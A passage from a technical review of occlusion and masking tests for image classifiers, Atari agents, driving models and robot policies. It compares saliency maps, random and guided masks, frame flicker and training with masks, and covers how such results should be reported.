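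In other comparisons, models outperform people. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 people and 24 models on pictures covered by randomly placed circles, with between 7% and 100% of the image visible. Several models, mostly ones trained on images paired with text, scored higher than the people. But the people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so their score is a poor estimate of how well the pictures can be classified from the visible pixels. Models trained only on images often answered "clock" or "bottle", whose features resemble the circular masks, which means they were partly classifying the mask.

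A small loss of accuracy can also be misleading when a model scores poorly to begin with. *PoseBench* (2026), which tests how well vision models capture an object's pose, finds that DeiT III barely gets worse as more of the object is hidden, but its score is between 0.53 and 0.57 out of 1 at every level of visibility. The DINOv2 models also degrade little, and they start from a much higher score.

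### Artificial and natural occluders

Kassaw and colleagues also added artificial occluders to their unoccluded images. The table shows accuracy when more than half of the object is hidden. These results are for the full test set, which is harder than the subset that people saw.

| Model | Real occlusion | Black boxes | Zebra-print boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 59.4% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 69.8% |
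| DeiT | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| ViT | 47.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |

Swin leads DeiT by two points on real occlusion and by 40 on zebra-print boxes. ViT, the original vision transformer, matches ResNet-50 on real occlusion but scores less than half as much on black boxes. This is roughly the opposite of the 2021 result, in which ResNet-50 failed on images with scattered black patches while the transformers still performed well. The two studies differ in mask shape, images and training, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

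Kassaw and colleagues still conclude that artificial occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones when ranking models. Their statistical test only rules out random rankings, which is weak support for that conclusion. With every occluder, the best Swin ranked fourth or higher among the 14 models, and the weakest model ranked twelfth or lower. Artificial masks can evidently separate very good models from very poor ones, but they can be quite misleading for close comparisons, as the results for ViT and DeiT show.

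One reason is that a natural occluder adds visual features of its own as well as hiding some of the object's. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) gives the example of a cat in front of a vehicle, where units that respond to fur become active and distort the network's response to the vehicle. A plain box lacks such features. Consistent with this, *OASIC* (2026) improves classification by detecting the occluder and painting it grey, even though this reveals no more of the object.

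Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects*, trained four copies of one convolutional network. They trained one copy only on clear images, and the other three respectively on images covered by computer-generated shapes in plain colours, outlines of real objects in plain colours, and real objects with their texture intact. All three kinds of occlusion training raised accuracy on occluded test images.

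Coggan and Tong then compared each network with 30 people, checking whether the same occluders were hard for both. Training with natural outlines made the network more human-like, and natural texture increased the similarity further, but computer-generated shapes had no such effect. They cautioned that some training occluders looked more like the test occluders than others did, so a network could score well on accuracy through familiarity.

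Coggan and Tong (2026), in *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks*, extended the work to transformers and found that networks trained on artificial occluders remained vulnerable to natural ones. They argue that the common artificial masks are unsuitable for evaluating or training robustness to real occlusion.

This conflicts with Kassaw and colleagues less than it appears to, because the models they ranked were fine-tuned on images without occlusion. A model trained on images with boxes may score well on boxes because of that training, and the same may be true of agents trained and tested with random masks.

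### From one label to a series of actions

High classification accuracy under occlusion doesn't show that the visible pixels are enough for a robot to act on. A classifier can recognise a bowl from its visible rim, but a robot arm must also locate the bowl to within a centimetre or so. A mask that leaves the bowl recognisable may hide the edge that the gripper has to grasp.

Unlike a classifier tested on single images, an agent can receive more than one view. It may be able to move its camera, wait for an obstruction to pass, or remember what it saw earlier. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) contrast feedforward networks, which analyse each frame separately, with recurrent ones, which carry forward a compressed record of recent experience. An agent with such a record could reach for a bowl it saw two seconds ago, even if a classifier given only the current frame would fail to recognise it.

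Errors also have different consequences for an agent than for a classifier. Suppose a network misreads 1% of masked frames, independently, during a 600-step task. If a single misreading made the attempt fail, the agent would succeed about 0.24% of the time. If it could recover from every isolated misreading, it might succeed nearly always. With a fixed obstruction, the misreadings would probably come in long runs. After the first few, the robot arm would be out of position, and the network would be processing a scene that no test image contains.

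## Tests that mask one frame and measure the agent's output

Single-frame tests treat an agent much like a classifier, but because an agent's output is rarely just right or wrong, they measure how much masking changes the output. Determining whether the agent would have played or driven worse requires further evidence.

### Blurring one spot at a time

The Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied have a network with two outputs: the raw action scores, π, which the network then converts into probabilities, and V, an estimate of future reward. The frames measure 80 × 80 pixels, so blurring around every fifth pixel in each direction makes 256 altered copies of each frame. Each copy x' gets the action score S = ½·‖π(x) − π(x')‖² and a matching score for the value estimate:

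S_value = ½·(V(x) − V(x'))²

Plotting the scores at each spot gives one map for actions and one for value, and the two often differ. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a trained agent's action map centred on the ball and paddle. Its value map showed high scores at the far left of the wall from when the agent began to dig a tunnel there until the tunnel was complete.

Greydanus and colleagues also built a test case with a known answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, set the pixels' brightness to encode the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got hint pixels with random values. Both kinds of agent scored at or above human level and their play looked the same, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play, 36% picked the control agent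 as having the more robust strategy before seeing the maps, and 58% picked it afterward.

The Pong maps are harder to interpret. As the ball approached, blurring it hardly changed the action scores, while blurring the agent's own paddle did. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the agent had learned a fixed winning sequence against a predictable opponent. Another possible explanation is the agent's memory, since the test blurs only the current frame. An agent that had tracked the ball through the previous ten frames might not need to see it in the eleventh. Hiding the ball for the whole game would help separate these explanations.

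The action formula also has a weakness, since S may not reflect how much a mask changes the agent's behavior. A mask that turns the raw scores (2, 1, 0) into (5, 4, 3) leaves the action probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores, yet S is 13.5. If an agent always chooses the top-scoring action and rates two actions at 1.00 and 0.98, a mask that swaps those two scores changes what the agent does, but S is only 0.0004.

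### Using a map to place a mask

The tester turns such a map into a guided mask by ranking the spots by S and covering the highest-ranked ones up to a chosen area. The tester then compares the result with that of a mask of the same area placed elsewhere. The tester can make a new map for every frame or combine many maps into one, as Sohail and colleagues did with Integrated Gradients.

It is circular to validate the map by showing that blurring its highest-ranked spots changes the output more than blurring other spots, because the map records exactly those changes. Blurring ten spots together does add a little information, since the combined effect can be larger or smaller than the ten separate blurs would suggest, but almost any map made this way would pass the test. Validation needs something that did not go into the map, such as a known answer (the hint pixels), a different fill, or the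 outcome of a whole game.

The usual check on an attribution map is a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the output falls. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, decided against it because it is too similar to the way these maps are made. They compared five methods:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a plain square over the frame and records how the score of one chosen action changes.
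- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA also covers one spot at a time, but tries to count only changes that are specific to the chosen action.
- RISE applies hundreds or thousands of random masks and rates each pixel by how high the action scored when that pixel was visible.
- LIME cuts the frame into regions of similar pixels, deletes many combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

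RISE and LIME use random occlusion to build a map that can then guide an occlusion test, so random and guided tests are not entirely separate.

The agents played Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Each agent's network predicts the future reward for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

Huber and colleagues first checked whether the maps depend on what the agent has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random values, one layer after another starting from the output, and made a new map each time. If a map stays almost the same after this, it cannot faithfully explain the agent's decisions. Noise Sensitivity did poorly, as its maps changed little when the output layer became random. Replacing the blur with black made no real difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely solved the problem, so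 the fault was in the formula for S, not the fill.

Their other test, an insertion metric, starts with a fully hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is good, the chosen action's score should rise early, which makes the area under the curve large. Huber and colleagues ran this on 1,000 frames per game, hiding pixels with either black or random noise. They measured both the predicted reward and the "advantage", which is how much better the chosen action looks than the alternatives.

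No method did well on every version, even though Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen among them with the same metric. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives these results for predicted reward in Pac-Man (higher is better).

| Map | Test hides pixels with black | Test hides pixels with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Made with a black square | 3.08 | 0.54 |
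| Made with a grey square | Close to the random map | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The map made with black is excellent when the test uses black and worse than a random map when it uses noise. The map made with grey shows the reverse pattern. The metric divides each score by the score for the complete frame, so a result of 3 means that the agent valued the partly hidden frames about three times as highly as the complete one. Such a result suggests that these frames are very strange to the network. The paper concludes that each map shows only how sensitive the agent is to one kind of perturbation.

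If the map used to place a guided mask and the test use the same fill, the mask is almost certain to show a strong effect. If they use different fills, the map may be no better than chance at finding the important areas. It is probably best to judge the mask by task success, with a random mask of the same area and fill as the control.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents VisionMask, a newer approach that trains a second network to draw the map. It leaves the agent unchanged and produces a separate map for each action. Training rewards the second network when the agent still chooses its original action after seeing only the highlighted pixels, and when the agent's output favors no action after it sees only the rest. A further term in the training objective keeps the highlighted area small.

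Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. In Super Mario Bros, the agent chose its original action on 95.9% of frames when it saw only what VisionMask highlighted, against 16.9% for the maps of Greydanus and colleagues. In a highway driving simulator, the figures were much closer, at 98.1% and 92.7%. VisionMask's lead here is not very surprising, because its training optimises something close to this measure, and the older maps were never meant to select which parts of the frame an agent sees. Deletion and insertion tests are somewhat more independent of that training, and VisionMask led on both in every environment except Super Mario Bros, where RISE did slightly better on deletion.

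The fill also affected the scores in Super Mario Bros, where Zuo and colleagues found that a background fill gave the best insertion score and black gave the best deletion score. A paper that reported only one of these tests could have recommended either fill, depending on which one.

### What a map can explain

Even an accurate map shows only how much the output changed when particular pixels in one frame were altered in a particular way. People usually want to know more than that. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

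Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims by changing the game itself, whereas a painted mask changes only the pixels. They used a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter move objects, so the altered frames are ones the game could draw.

One claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, based on a map that is bright around a tunnel in the bricks. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways, but it did not. The response was weaker with the bricks shifted left and stronger with them shifted right, and mirroring the whole scene did not restore the pattern. The original map may still have been correct for its own frame, but the general explanation failed because the response depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

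In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues held the score fixed, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These interventions hardly changed the maps but did change the rewards, often because the agent died early. The correlation between the change in the map and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. A third claim, that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach, also failed, because moving an enemy nearer had almost no effect on how strongly the map highlighted it.

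They conclude that these maps are useful for finding hypotheses but unreliable as explanations. Huber and colleagues qualify this critique by noting that when a hypothesis drawn from a map turns out to be false, either the map or the person's reading of it may have been wrong. This matters less for an occlusion test that uses the map only to choose where the mask goes, because the test doesn't require explaining why the agent responds there.

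### What the fill adds

A single-frame test measures the effect of the fill together with the effect of the missing information. When simulated robot arms in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* responded to a blurred spot as if it were the target, the map showed a strong response at places where the blur had hidden nothing important. An average of ordinary frames worked better as a fill. The target moves from one attempt to the next, so it nearly vanishes from the average, while the table and floor remain. The patch then shows roughly what would appear there if the target were somewhere else.

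An average image works less well as the fill for objects whose position barely varies. In the LIBERO scene with the bowl and drawer, the bowl always starts within the same five-centimetre square. The average of many starting frames would contain a blurry bowl in about the right place, which would reveal what the mask is supposed to hide.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term "missingness bias" for the general problem of a network responding to the pattern of missing areas instead of to what is still visible. They removed 16 × 16 patches from ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out random patches, the convolutional network ResNet-50 increasingly classified the images as "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", labels that fit a photograph covered in black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions were unrelated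 to the original subject. Its prediction also changed quickly when they removed the least important patches first.

This bias can make a test of attribution maps useless. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with four sets of LIME maps: the network's own, those of an identical network trained from a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. Blacking out the highest-ranked regions changed the network's answers at about the same rate for all four sets, because the black patches did so much damage that their location hardly mattered.

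Vision transformers avoid the problem because they process an image as separate patches, so a tester can delete some patches without replacing them. With this method, the transformer mostly kept its original answer or changed to a related one, and its own maps clearly outperformed the random ones. A tester could try the same method on a robot policy that uses a vision transformer to process its camera images, although later parts of the policy may require a fixed number of patches.

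Random masks can also bias the comparison. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that removing pixels at random can change a classifier's answers more than removing them in an orderly way, because the scattered pattern is itself confusing. If a guided test covers one compact object and its control covers scattered pixels, the control may look more disruptive because of its pattern rather than the importance of the pixels it covers.

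### Removing pixels and retraining

If the trouble is that the network has never seen masked images, one answer is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
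2. Replace the top 10% with the average colour, and repeat with larger shares up to 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered set of images, five times over.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed.

A good attribution method should remove the useful pixels first, so its networks should end up less accurate than those in the random condition.

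Hooker and colleagues showed the need for retraining with a simple example. They created data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative features had been removed first. With retraining, it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

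An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there, but the original network could not use it. A score near zero under a heavy random mask is therefore weak evidence of how much information the mask removed, and this applies to ResNet-50's collapse in the PatchDrop experiment of Naseer and colleagues.

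By this standard, several popular attribution methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did much better. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry maps, so a high ROAR score may partly reflect how smooth a map is.

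The larger limitation is that ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the original. Jain and colleagues got a similar benefit by retraining ResNet-50 with half the patches missing, but that also produces a new model. Retraining is acceptable for finding out which pixels carry information, but not for finding out whether a particular robot policy depends on seeing the bowl. A policy retrained without the bowl might learn to use the drawer, the wrist camera or a spatial prior, or even to reach for the bowl-shaped hole. Its success would show that the task is possible without the bowl's pixels, but the original policy might still fail every time without them.

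### A driving model with a matched control

*Auto-JEPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares guided and random masks on a driving model in thousands of recorded scenes. The model receives four frames from a front camera, the car's last four positions and a route command. It uses these to predict an "intent", a list of 8 × 1,024 numbers that represents the car's path over the next four seconds. It then finds the 300 most similar paths in a memory of about 110,000 recorded paths, and further networks choose among them.

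Yang and colleagues masked every visible road user in all four frames, and separately masked random regions with the same total area. They measured the effect as

change = 1 − cos(Z, Z')

where Z and Z' are the intents before and after masking, and cos is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Over 15,364 scenes, the average change was 0.080 with road users masked and 0.027 with random regions masked, a ratio of about three. The guided mask had the larger effect in 71.1% of the scenes.

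In the other 4,400 or so, the random mask changed the intent at least as much. The model may still have taken the traffic into account in these scenes. If the only other cars are parked or far away, a good plan shouldn't depend on them, while a random mask might hide a traffic light or the edge of the road. A random mask can also cover a car. In some scenes, the self-driving car's recent motion and the route command, which neither mask touched, may have determined the plan. But the group could also include scenes where the model ignored a vehicle it should have reacted to. To tell these cases apart, a tester would need to know for each scene whether the traffic should have changed the plan.

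Part of the average threefold ratio may come from where the masks were and not from the vehicles, because road users tend to be on the road ahead, whereas random regions often fall on sky or buildings. Masking an empty stretch of road would be a stricter control. The model had also trained on images with randomly erased regions and missing frames, which may have made it less sensitive to random holes than to car-shaped ones. Still, the effect is so consistent over so many scenes that the intent probably does depend on other road users.

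Some individual scenes support this. The chosen path shifted when a car directly ahead that affected the driving was hidden, but stayed essentially unchanged when the hidden car was in the next lane and did not interact. In a stop-and-go scene, hiding even the more important vehicle shifted the path only slightly, but the unmasked plan there moved the car just 17 centimetres. Yang and colleagues report driving scores only for unmasked input, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have driven worse with masked input.

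### From a changed output to a failed task

The Pong agent shows that a large change in output can be harmless. Once it had played a shot that its opponent could not return, the maps of Greydanus and colleagues centred entirely on the ball. Blurring the ball then changed the output strongly, although neither paddle could affect the point any more.

A small response does not guarantee safety either. In the experiments with robot arms, the testers added a red cube of the same colour and width as the target. They compared two agents for the same arm, one of which also received readings from its joints. The map for the agent without joint readings showed a strong response to the cube, and the map for the other showed very little. Yet both agents' success rates fell about as much, from 99.5% to 27% without joint readings and to 26% with them.

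Whether small errors add up depends on their direction. Suppose a mask shifts each movement of a robot arm by 1 mm along one axis. If each shift is independent and equally likely to go left or right, the arm will typically be about 1 cm off after 100 steps, because the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. If every shift goes left, the arm ends up 10 cm off and may miss the bowl. Every frame gets the same score S in both cases, because squaring the difference discards its direction. The agent may correct the drift if it can still see the bowl, but a mask that hides the bowl may also hide what the agent needs to detect the error.

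## Full-task tests with random masks and lost frames

Testers can see whether small errors cancel out or build up only if the agent has to keep acting under the mask. The simplest random test of this kind hides the whole image some of the time.

### Blanking whole frames

In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) made Atari screens flicker. At each time step, the agent received either the full game screen or an image of zeros, with equal probability. Because the draws were independent, blackouts lasted two steps on average, and only one in 512 lasted ten or more.

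They trained three agents on flickering Pong. Two were Deep Q-Networks (DQNs), which predict the future reward of each action from a fixed stack of recent frames. One used four frames and the other used ten. The third, a recurrent version called DRQN, receives one frame at a time and keeps information from earlier frames in an LSTM, a layer with a memory that it updates at every step. DRQN trained on ten-step sequences, the same length of history as the ten-frame DQN.

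A Pong score lies between −21 and 21. DRQN averaged 12.1 and the ten-frame DQN −9.9. The four-frame DQN did worse still.

These scores reflect memory at least as much as vision, because the visible frames were no harder to interpret than usual. An agent needs at least two visible frames of Pong to estimate the ball's direction. With half the frames blank, a stack of four contains fewer than two visible frames 31% of the time, compared with 1% for a stack of ten. The ten-frame DQN therefore almost always had the information it needed and still lost, while DRQN learned to use much the same history.

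Hausknecht and Stone also examined the recurrent layer during blackouts. They replayed the same games through the same network with every frame visible and compared the layer's activity in the two runs. On blank steps, the activity differed from the full-visibility run about as much as it differed from the activity at the last visible frame. The network had partly updated its estimate of the game but had not fully inferred the missing information.

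Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, neither type of agent had a systematic advantage, and in the shooting game Beam Rider the DQN scored 1,686 against DRQN's 618. The effect of flicker also varied greatly between games, so saying that an agent "tolerates losing half its frames" means little without the name of the game. In Asteroids, DRQN scored 1,032 when it trained and played on flickering screens and 1,020 on normal ones. In Frostbite, the scores were 414 and 2,875.

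A good score under masks may also have little to do with memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, removed position or velocity readings from simulated walking robots. Recurrent networks with incomplete readings often outperformed memoryless networks with complete ones, so something other than missing information was limiting the memoryless networks. Making the networks wider also raised scores. Tao and colleagues recommend "memory improvable" tasks, where otherwise similar agents do clearly better when they receive more information. For flickering Pong, a tester could get an upper reference score by training the same recurrent network on a steady screen, and a lower one by training a network that uses only the current frame.

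Tao and colleagues also argue that simply masking input features does not represent visual occlusion. The same objection applies to blanking whole frames. When a cup blocks the view of a bowl, the robot still receives an ordinary image of everything else, and the blockage may last for the whole task. A blank frame is probably easier for a network to recognise as uninformative than a partly blocked image.

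Memory can also prolong the effects of a mask. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), which introduces Atari-style games in fully and partially observable versions, shows that unfamiliar situations can contaminate an agent's memory and disturb its policy far into the future. If an agent never saw blank frames in training, a short blackout might cause a failure long after the picture returns, which a tester who scores only the masked steps would miss.

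### Dropping parts of the image while driving

Some tests of driving models hide random parts of the image. Many of these models use a vision transformer, which converts each image patch into a list of numbers called a token, so a tester can set some tokens to zero instead of painting over pixels.

In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) compared two such masks on DrivoR, a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Their version takes 3,936 patches from a single front camera. The rule-based mask weakens each token in proportion to how much of its patch shows sky, vegetation or buildings, so a patch that is 90% sky keeps a tenth of its strength. This reverses guided masking by removing what should not matter. The random mask zeroes an equivalent number of tokens, chosen anew for each frame. They applied each mask either at the input,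 before the patches exchange any information, or after the network's second-to-last block of layers.

| Mask | At the input | Near the end of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| Background rule | 42.9 | 45.1 |

Without masks, DrivoR scored 46.3 on NAVSIM-v2. The score combines safety rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, with measures of progress and comfort. The benchmark first scores a plan made from a real camera image. It then scores plans made from rendered views at slightly different starting positions, giving more weight to positions near where the first plan would have left the car. This partly captures the effect of earlier errors on later images, but the model does not drive continuously under the mask.

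The masks were present in both training and testing, so the drop from 46.3 to 39.7 is the difference between two separately trained models, one of which never had the complete set of tokens. It shows how much random token loss lowers the performance of a model that could adapt to it during training. A model trained on complete images might do much worse under the same masks, as Hooker and colleagues' original classifier did compared with the retrained ones, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

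Zhang and colleagues report that scores vary by about one point between training runs, so the background rule's 3.2-point advantage over random masking at the input is probably real, while the 0.2-point difference near the end of the network is noise. Even the background rule lowered the score by 3.4 points at the input, which they attribute to the early layers using context from the full image. Near the end of the network, the tokens have already exchanged information, so zeroing some of them removes much less of it. The score of 45.3 is therefore weak evidence that the model could cope with an obstructed camera.

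*See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops parts of the image to improve driving. For every frame, the method selects a random share of the patches and uses BLIP-2, a pretrained image-and-language model, to compute a descriptor for each, equivalent to a token. These descriptors keep their original positions, and zeros replace the rest. A small network then produces the steering and throttle commands. The selection continues while the car drives, and at a 50% share the system runs 2.4 times as fast because it doesn't compute the dropped descriptors.

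In this full-task test, the model drove continuously in a simulator built from real footage, for 100 episodes of about 20 seconds per condition. The score is the share of the episode time that passed before the model left its lane, hit or nearly hit something, or turned more than 30 degrees from the lane's direction. Training covered rural roads on dry summer days, and testing added 14 unfamiliar conditions, such as snow, night, city streets and animals on the road.

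Drive Anywhere, the earlier system that uses every descriptor, averaged 84.2% in the unfamiliar conditions. The new method averaged 88.3% when it kept 70% of the descriptors, 90.4% with 50% and 88.7% with 30%. Eight of the nine variants that Mallak and colleagues trained beat Drive Anywhere. The largest gain, from 62% to 82%, came on city streets on a dry summer day.

These results show that random dropping can help a policy handle new surroundings. They don't show how well it handles occlusion, because dropping half the descriptors removes far less than half the information. BLIP-2 processes the whole image before any descriptors are dropped, and each descriptor contains traces of other patches. Mallak and colleagues found that 17 of 64 statistical components captured 90% of the variation among descriptors. A leaf on the lens, by contrast, would alter the image before BLIP-2 processed it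 and could affect every descriptor. Mallak and colleagues also didn't place masks over important objects or test Drive Anywhere with missing descriptors.

The two driving studies conflict less than they seem to. Random dropping was most harmful when it came before the patches had exchanged information, and both studies found that models could adapt well to later dropping. Late dropping improved one system and slightly lowered the other's score, but the reason is unclear because the models, training data and benchmarks all differ.

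### Training on the masks

Hausknecht and Stone ran two further experiments that show why training exposure matters. In the first, they tested Pong agents that had trained with half the frames blank on different shares of visible frames. DRQN improved as more frames became visible and was nearly perfect when none were blank. The ten-frame DQN did best near the rate it had trained on and got worse with more visible frames. It had adapted to that amount of flicker, so a test at the training rate alone would have overstated how well it coped with changes in its input.

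In the second test, they trained agents on normal screens in nine games and then made the screens flicker. Both kinds of agent lost much of their performance, but DRQN kept a larger share at every level of flicker. This is a better test of robustness to unexpected frame loss, because neither agent had trained on blank frames. The results are averages of each agent's score as a percentage of its original score, which is hard to interpret for the two games where the original scores were negative.

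An agent trained with random masks may pass a similar random test and still fail when a key object disappears from view. The patch calculations showed that small scattered masks rarely hide a whole object, so the agent gets plenty of practice at recognising a bowl from fragments but almost none at acting without seeing it. In the few training images where the mask covers the whole bowl, the human demonstrator still moves straight to it, so training could strengthen the agent's prior about where the bowl is. The agent would then look robust only in tests that leave the bowl in its usual place.

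The design of the training masks can make a large difference even when the test has no masks. In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one WAM on 50 simulated two-armed tasks, each with 50 demonstrations against a fixed background. They left half the training samples intact. In the rest, they masked a random share, from 0 to 100%, of one of the three camera images. They did not mask the actions or future video frames that the model had to predict.

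They then tested each policy with its original background and with new table and wall textures, in 1,500 attempts per condition.

| Training masks | Success, original background | Success, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| Square patches, each in its own colour | 79.2% | 22.2% |
| Random Erasing (one plain rectangle) | 78.4% | 27.4% |
| Square patches, all in one colour | 79.4% | 30.1% |
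| Single pixels, all in one colour | 82.7% | 34.8% |
| Structured shapes, plain object cut-outs | 80.6% | 50.6% |
| Structured shapes, textured object cut-outs | 79.2% | 53.4% |

The structured shapes are a mixture of object cut-outs and artificial patterns from a collection that Coggan and Tong made for their work on classifiers. With plain cut-outs, the structured shapes reached 50.6%, against 27.4% for Random Erasing, although both designs drew the share of the image to mask from the same distribution. Adding natural texture to the cut-outs made little difference. The arrangement of the masked areas therefore seems to matter a good deal, but Ding and colleagues did not isolate which geometric property helps. The artificial patterns also kept their varied colours, so colour may explain part of the gap. Each design had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

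The table shows how mask geometry in training affects performance against new backgrounds. It does not measure robustness to occlusion, because no test image contained a mask. The policy that scored 50.6% might handle a hidden object better or worse than the one that scored 27.4%.

Masks probably help by discouraging the policy from relying on the background. Ding and colleagues redrew identical robot states with different textures and measured how much the predicted actions changed. On their scale, the change was 0.247 without training masks, 0.138 with Random Erasing and 0.083 with plain structured shapes. Structured shapes had a smaller advantage on a second benchmark, where the training backgrounds already varied. Policies trained with them scored 70.6%, compared with 68.9% for single-colour pixel masks and 53.9% for no masks.

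Tests on a real robot fit this explanation. Training with structured masks on all cameras raised success on an unfamiliar blue tabletop from 0.7% to 78.0%. With unrelated objects added to the scene instead, success rose only from 49.3% to 56.0%.

To find out whether training with masks improves robustness to occlusion, a tester would need to compare policies trained with and without masks, testing both on clear images, on the masks used in training and on a new mask design. Tests with masks over the key object, along with matched controls, would then show whether the benefit holds when the most important information for the task is hidden.

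### What a report of a random test must state

Another tester should be able to generate the same masks from the report and judge what they removed. This requires seven pieces of information:

- The probability distribution. "Half the patches" can mean exactly half in every frame, or a separate coin toss for each patch. Mallak and colleagues tried both. With 256 patches, the coin tosses typically produce a count within about eight of 128.
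- The area, as an average and a range for each camera. The masks in Ding and colleagues' table hid about a quarter of one camera's image on average, but individual masks ranged from almost nothing to almost everything. Spreading the same total area over three cameras reduced success against new backgrounds from 53.4% to 41.2%.
- The geometry, including the size of each masked region relative to the key object. In a simulator, the tester can also count how often the masks hide that object completely.
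- The persistence of each mask. The report should give the number of observations between draws and the typical length of a blackout.
- The fill, and where it enters the network. A zero may mean black in a raw image but an average colour after the software rescales pixel values. Ding and colleagues got 20.6% success when they coloured patches in the image and 17.0% when they blocked tokens from the model's attention instead, with the same distribution of masked shares.
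- The seeds, with separate counts for training runs, starting positions and mask draws. Many attempts with one trained policy reveal nothing about how much a second training run would differ.
- The training exposure. This includes masks that developers added as routine data augmentation, like the erased regions in Yang and colleagues' driving model. The report should also give each agent's unmasked score.

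For the bowl-and-drawer task, a tester might write: "For every new observation, we blacked out 49 of the main camera's 196 patches, drawn uniformly without replacement, and left the wrist camera clear. The masks hid the whole bowl in 0.4% of observations. We trained three policies without masks and ran each for 50 masked and 50 unmasked attempts from the same starting positions. We publish the seeds for training, starting positions and masks." A reader could see from the 0.4% figure that the test almost never hid the whole bowl.

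## Full-task tests that hide chosen objects

Random masks seldom hide a whole object, so they reveal little about whether a robot needs to see the bowl it is picking up. A more direct test is to cover the bowl and let the robot attempt the task. Three studies of robot policies hid chosen objects this way in 2026. Two of them tested some of the same policies on the same LIBERO tasks and got almost opposite results.

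### A mask with matched controls

*See like a Robot* provides the cleanest comparison because it also applies the same mask to an unimportant area. Its policy, SeeR-VLA, is a version of the VLA π0.5 that also receives a map of the 3D position of every visible point. The masking test used eight simulated pick-and-place tasks and changed only this map.

| Hidden part of the position map | Success rate |
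|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9% |
| Scattered random pixels | 52.5% |
| The target-and-robot mask, shifted to an irrelevant place | 51.5% |
| The target and the robot | 42.1% |

The last two masks had the same area and shape, so the 9.4-point difference between them is the best estimate of the effect of hiding these particular objects. The main experiments used 1,200 attempts for these eight tasks. If each masked condition had as many, chance would typically shift the difference between two conditions by about two points. In that case, the 9.4-point effect is almost certainly real, but the 1.4-point drop with the shifted mask could be noise.

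The way the hidden areas were filled also makes this test unusually clean. The testers replaced the hidden coordinates with a mask token, and during training a learned token of this kind had stood for missing or very distant depth readings. The policy therefore probably had an input that meant "missing", which may be why hiding random pixels barely reduced its performance.

The colour images stayed intact, however, so the robot could still see the target, and the test measures only how much SeeR-VLA depends on explicit 3D coordinates. Plain π0.5, which has no position map, succeeded 45.2% of the time on the same eight tasks. Adding the map raised the success rate by 7.7 points, and hiding the map's most important part lowered it by 10.8, so the masked policy did slightly worse than plain π0.5.

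Because the mask covered the target and the robot together, the success rates don't show which of them mattered more. *See like a Robot* also measured how strongly a small change in each coordinate would alter the planned movement. Coordinates on the target object had the strongest effects, but this is a single-frame measurement and may not predict whether hiding the target or hiding the robot would cause more failures.

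### Hiding objects from six robot policies

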